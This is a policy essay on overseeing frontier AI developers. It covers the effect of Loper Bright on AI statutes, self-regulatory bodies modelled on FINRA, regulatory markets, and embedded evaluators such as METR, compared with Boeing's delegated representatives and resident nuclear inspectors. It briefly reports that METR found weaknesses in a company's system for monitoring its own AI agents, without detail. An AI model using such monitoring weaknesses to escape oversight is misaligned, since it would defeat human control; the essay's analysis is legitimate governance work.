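Until 2024, American courts generally accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they must still respect a law that openly leaves a choice to an agency, for instance by letting it make whatever rules are "appropriate". The ruling also left in place their deference to agencies' findings of fact.

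Vague wording is therefore no longer a reliable way to give an agency discretion, because it may give the discretion to judges. The FRONTIER Act contains both an explicit grant of discretion and vague wording. It directs the Under Secretary to update the minimum requirements as the official "determines to be necessary or appropriate". But it defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". If the Secretary suspended a model because of a danger expected in 18 months, the developer could ask a court to rule that the danger was not impending, and the judge would not have to defer to the Secretary's reading.

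The ruling complicates the plan to begin with principles. If Congress required only that frontier models be safe, or imposed a duty of care on developers, companies and the regulator would argue over the meaning in court, perhaps for years. A Senate draft would have imposed such a duty, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Congress could avoid these disputes by stating that the regulator decides what the principle requires and by naming the factors to consider. Schuett and colleagues' approach remains possible in the United States, but a statute has to grant the discretion explicitly.

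It is uncertain whether involving the courts makes capture more or less likely. A company cannot offer a federal judge a job as easily as it can a regulator, and court hearings are mostly public. But lawsuits favour whoever can pay for years of expert argument, and an agency that expects to be sued may interpret its powers narrowly.

Loper Bright also does little to restrain the power that the White House used against Fable, because the 2018 export control law exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of agencies. Judges could scrutinize a civil regulator designed by Congress more closely than they scrutinize officials acting in the name of national security, which gives an administration a reason to prefer the less accountable route.

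### What carries over from banks, drugs and utilities

Evidence from another industry applies to AI when the mechanism behind it depends only on conditions that AI shares. One example is the finding that firms skew the figures that determine their own regulatory burden. It applies because AI companies supply much of the evidence about their models, gain from a favourable result and know more than the officials who read that evidence. However, the size of the bias in German banks can't be used to estimate its size in AI.

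In the electricity cases, utilities went to the legislature when the commission was hostile and relied on the commission when a friend ran it. Leading AI companies already both propose statutes and negotiate with officials, so a reform that limits only one of these routes will probably shift their lobbying to the other.

The 2 percent closure line for failing banks is only an analogy for AI rules. The line works fairly well for banks because equity directly measures how close a bank is to insolvency, and hundreds of failures have shown where the danger lies. Training computation measures the size of a project, and its relation to danger changes every year. A mandatory response to a computation figure would be as automatic as the bank rule but much less well targeted.

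The evidence that bank examiners' judgment adds information also applies less well to AI than it seems to. Researchers could check examiners' judgments against how loans at thousands of banks later performed. AI evaluators have examined only a small number of models, for risks that have mostly not occurred, so nobody knows whether their judgments predict anything. The same lack of outcome data limits comparisons with the FDA, because its reviewers can ask for a controlled trial of a drug, but a developer cannot run a controlled trial of losing control of a model.

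## Evaluators and self-regulatory bodies for frontier AI

Because governments have few people who can judge frontier models, several proposals would give this work to private bodies. A private evaluator has about as much discretion as a government official, but it relies on others for work, money and access, and a company that controls any of these can influence it. In Gujarat, factory auditors reported far more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. An AI evaluator's independence therefore depends partly on who selects, pays and can dismiss it, and who receives its findings.

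### A FINRA for AI

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, usually funded by its industry, that sets and enforces standards under government supervision. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers and answers to the SEC. Thomas (2026), who proposed a similar body for AI in April, reports that Google adopted the idea in June and that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in July that he wanted such a body working before the end of the year.

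Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. AI companies would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it and could veto its decisions. Its board would include both independent directors and industry representatives. The FARO could pay market salaries, and its staff could hold security clearances.

At first the FARO would judge very little itself. Each company would write its own safety framework, hire an auditor to check once a year whether it had followed the framework, and confirm this to the FARO before releasing a materially new model. The auditor would work from a standard set of documents. The company could address the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finalised the report, which would then go to the FARO in confidence. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had technical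 standards to apply.

In those early years the company would choose and pay its auditor, as the Gujarat plants did. Auditors normally let a company respond to a draft, and this gets some problems fixed sooner. But with confidentiality as well, the public would see neither the original finding nor the final one. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* adds that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem.

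The small number of frontier developers would also make a FARO vulnerable to pressure from the companies that fund it. If five companies split a $100 million annual budget equally, two that resisted a fee increase would account for 40 percent of the funding. FINRA has thousands of members, so few of them could exert that kind of pressure alone. A fee fixed by statute would remove much of the problem, but it would give the companies another law to lobby over.

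### What happened when brokers regulated themselves

In 1938 Congress authorised self-regulation for brokers who traded outside the stock exchanges, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) began work the next year. By the 1990s it both policed dealers and owned Nasdaq, the market on which they traded. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in eighths at the time, so avoiding odd eighths kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and then sold them lost at least $250 to the gap instead of as little as $125.

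The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had gained undue influence over the NASD, which had failed to enforce its rules against them. The NASD separated its regulatory arm from the market and agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. In 2007 that arm merged with its counterpart at the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. This case comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof than most accusations of capture, because the public's losses could be measured and the SEC traced part of the failure to the dealers' influence. Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because researchers had access to price quotes, whereas they would have no similar data if audit reports were confidential.

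Government supervision eventually corrected the NASD, and that supervision has grown since. The Cato Institute (2026) describes a gradual transfer of authority from FINRA to the SEC, which increasingly sets the rules and reviews FINRA's decisions. Cato considers some of this justified because FINRA can fine firms and exclude them from the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court also found that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case, since a private body may not wield that much government power alone. A self-regulatory body for AI would need a supervising agency able to review technical decisions, so it would reduce the government's shortage of experts but not end it.

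FINRA's critics disagree about which way it leans. InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure* reports Representative Warren Davidson's complaint that it has authority over thousands of firms but is not subject to freedom-of-information law, the rules on agency procedure or congressional control of its budget. Brokers have long criticised it too. *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (Waddell, 2026) reports that an investor advocate at a House hearing in March 2026 called FINRA's current rule rewrite a "path towards securities industry appeasement."

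Some of FINRA's recent changes favour the firms. It now examines certain members every six years instead of every four, and routinely gives advance notice of the schedule, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. FINRA also chose two outside reviewers with industry ties to examine its enforcement work. The longer cycle is not proof of capture, because fewer visits could be a sensible way to concentrate on riskier firms, as the Gujarat board did.

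Defenders of self-regulation cite its speed and expertise. An article in Lawfare notes that financial regulators have refined the model for nearly a century and that most leading AI companies already belong to a common industry body. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making, though the newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA a year earlier. FINRA defends itself by saying that it protects investors at no cost to taxpayers. *HFSC Hearing*, from the securities industry's trade association SIFMA, supports the model but asks for reforms. An industry's approval of its own regulator is weak evidence either way, since firms might value its competence or its leniency.

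### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different use of private bodies in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved them. Every AI company would have to buy regulation from a licensed body of its choice, whereas Ball's plan lets a developer stay outside the system. Government officials would check results and withdraw the licence of any body that fell short.

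Competition is meant to reward the body that achieves the required outcome at the lowest cost, and the threat of losing a licence is meant to keep the bodies from competing on leniency. The design therefore moves the crucial judgment to the officials who measure outcomes. These officials need less expertise because they don't have to understand each company's methods, but they must be able to measure the outcomes within a reasonable time.

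Self-driving cars meet this condition because they cover enough miles to produce reliable accident rates, but catastrophes are too rare to meet it. Suppose the government will accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, and a lax private regulator allows 1 in 100. Ten years would pass without a disaster about 90 percent of the time under the lax regulator and 99 percent of the time under one that met the standard, so officials could learn almost nothing from a decade without a disaster about which kind they had licensed. They would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, and regulators and companies would both have reason to influence that judgment.

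### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with standing access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

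METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides whether a passage belongs in one. METR may then reveal that Anthropic made redactions and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay may matter as much as a redaction, because a warning about a model is less useful after the model's release.

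METR's first large assessment of Anthropic shows how such terms work. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held some fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts.

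Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell which reason explains a particular redaction. Lighter redaction was possible, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR found no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

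Control over the scope of a review can matter even more than control over its text, because a company that can cancel a check doesn't need to redact the findings. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' capabilities. METR had reached no conclusion on the question, so there is no sign that Anthropic was hiding a bad result.

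Even so, access gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up of its research at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version, which METR could read, had a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR also disagreed publicly with the company. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk from the models of mid-July was low but argues that they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

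*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges notes that METR has only about 35 staff, some of whom have close social ties to AI company employees, and that it accepts free use of models from the companies it assesses. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits that nobody can prove the money was always meant for METR.

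METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* reports about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so the funding objection is weaker than it looks. METR used the free tokens mostly to analyse Anthropic's own data. The prospect of a job is a more familiar risk. One member of the assessment team had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR disclosed all this, which is more than the patent office discloses about its examiners.

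Gyges's strongest point is that METR works inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have a legal right of entry that a bank cannot end. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. Of the three, a legal right of access would do the most to answer Gyges's objection.

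### Auditors by the end of December

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. In December the White House set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

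The timing is awkward because the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has to specify the minimum standards those auditors should check. The accord is voluntary and each company hires its own auditor, so it has the same weakness as Google's FARO did in its early years. Published standards would let outsiders compare audits. They would help more if the auditors had to publish their findings, or at least send them to an official the company cannot replace.

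### Boeing's representatives and nuclear inspectors

The FAA's use of Boeing employees shows what can happen when evaluators work for the company they evaluate. The agency has long let qualified people at aircraft makers approve designs on its behalf. The FAA appointed earlier representatives individually, and they dealt directly with its specialists. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the representatives itself. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down.

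According to the House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft (2020), at least four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator test, and none told the FAA. The design assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who replied had felt potential undue pressure, and 29 percent feared the consequences of reporting it. In 2020, Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve each representative and by outlawing interference with their work. It let the FAA keep delegating work to them because the agency could not hire enough engineers to do everything itself.

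Nuclear regulation uses a stricter form of embedding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two resident inspectors at each working nuclear power plant and limits each inspector to seven years at one site. Its rules require the plant to give inspectors the same immediate access as its employees and free office space. On paper, these terms are much like those Anthropic gives METR, except that a plant cannot withdraw them. The nuclear industry also pays for the inspectors, through fees that cover nearly all of the NRC's budget. Industry funding carries less risk of capture when the law sets the fee and the payer has no say over who does the work.

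| | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end the work | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's FARO, early audits | The AI company | The AI company | Presumably the AI company | The FARO, in confidence |
| Regulatory markets | The AI company, from licensed bodies | The AI company | The company by switching, or the government by revoking the licence | The private regulator, with government checks |
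| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | Anthropic | METR and Anthropic, then the public after redaction |
| Boeing's representatives before the crashes | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's managers and the FAA |
| Resident nuclear inspectors | The NRC | The NRC, from compulsory fees | The NRC | The NRC, which publishes inspection reports |

Rotation gives inspectors less time to grow close to a plant, much as alternating examinations do in banking, but some knowledge of the site is lost. It also doesn't prevent capture of the officials inspectors report to. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The NRC's inspector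 general later found that the agency had allowed the delay largely to save the owner money.

The SAFE AI outline, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies, is the current proposal closest to the nuclear model. Rotating inspectors would be harder in AI, since they could move among only about five companies.

### What employees can tell evaluators

Boeing's representatives had the relevant facts but did not pass them on. An embedded assessor faces the problem of getting such facts from the people who know them. Documents show only what a company chose to write down. Interviews with staff can reveal which documents to ask for, so an assessor depends on employees who feel free to talk.

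On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

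The public record does not show which account is right. A company has to be able to punish leaks of real secrets, including secrets that would help an attacker. But whichever account is right, other employees who cannot tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluator will not know what went unsaid. METR could still publish awkward findings about OpenAI. Later that month, after a three-week test, it reported several new weaknesses in the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents.

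Clear rules would protect employees who talk to assessors better than good intentions would. An agreement with an assessor could name the subjects that any employee may discuss, bar the company from disciplining anyone for those conversations, and require it to take a suspected breach to an outside arbiter before dismissing anyone. Congress gave Boeing's representatives some protection of this kind only after the 737 MAX crashes.
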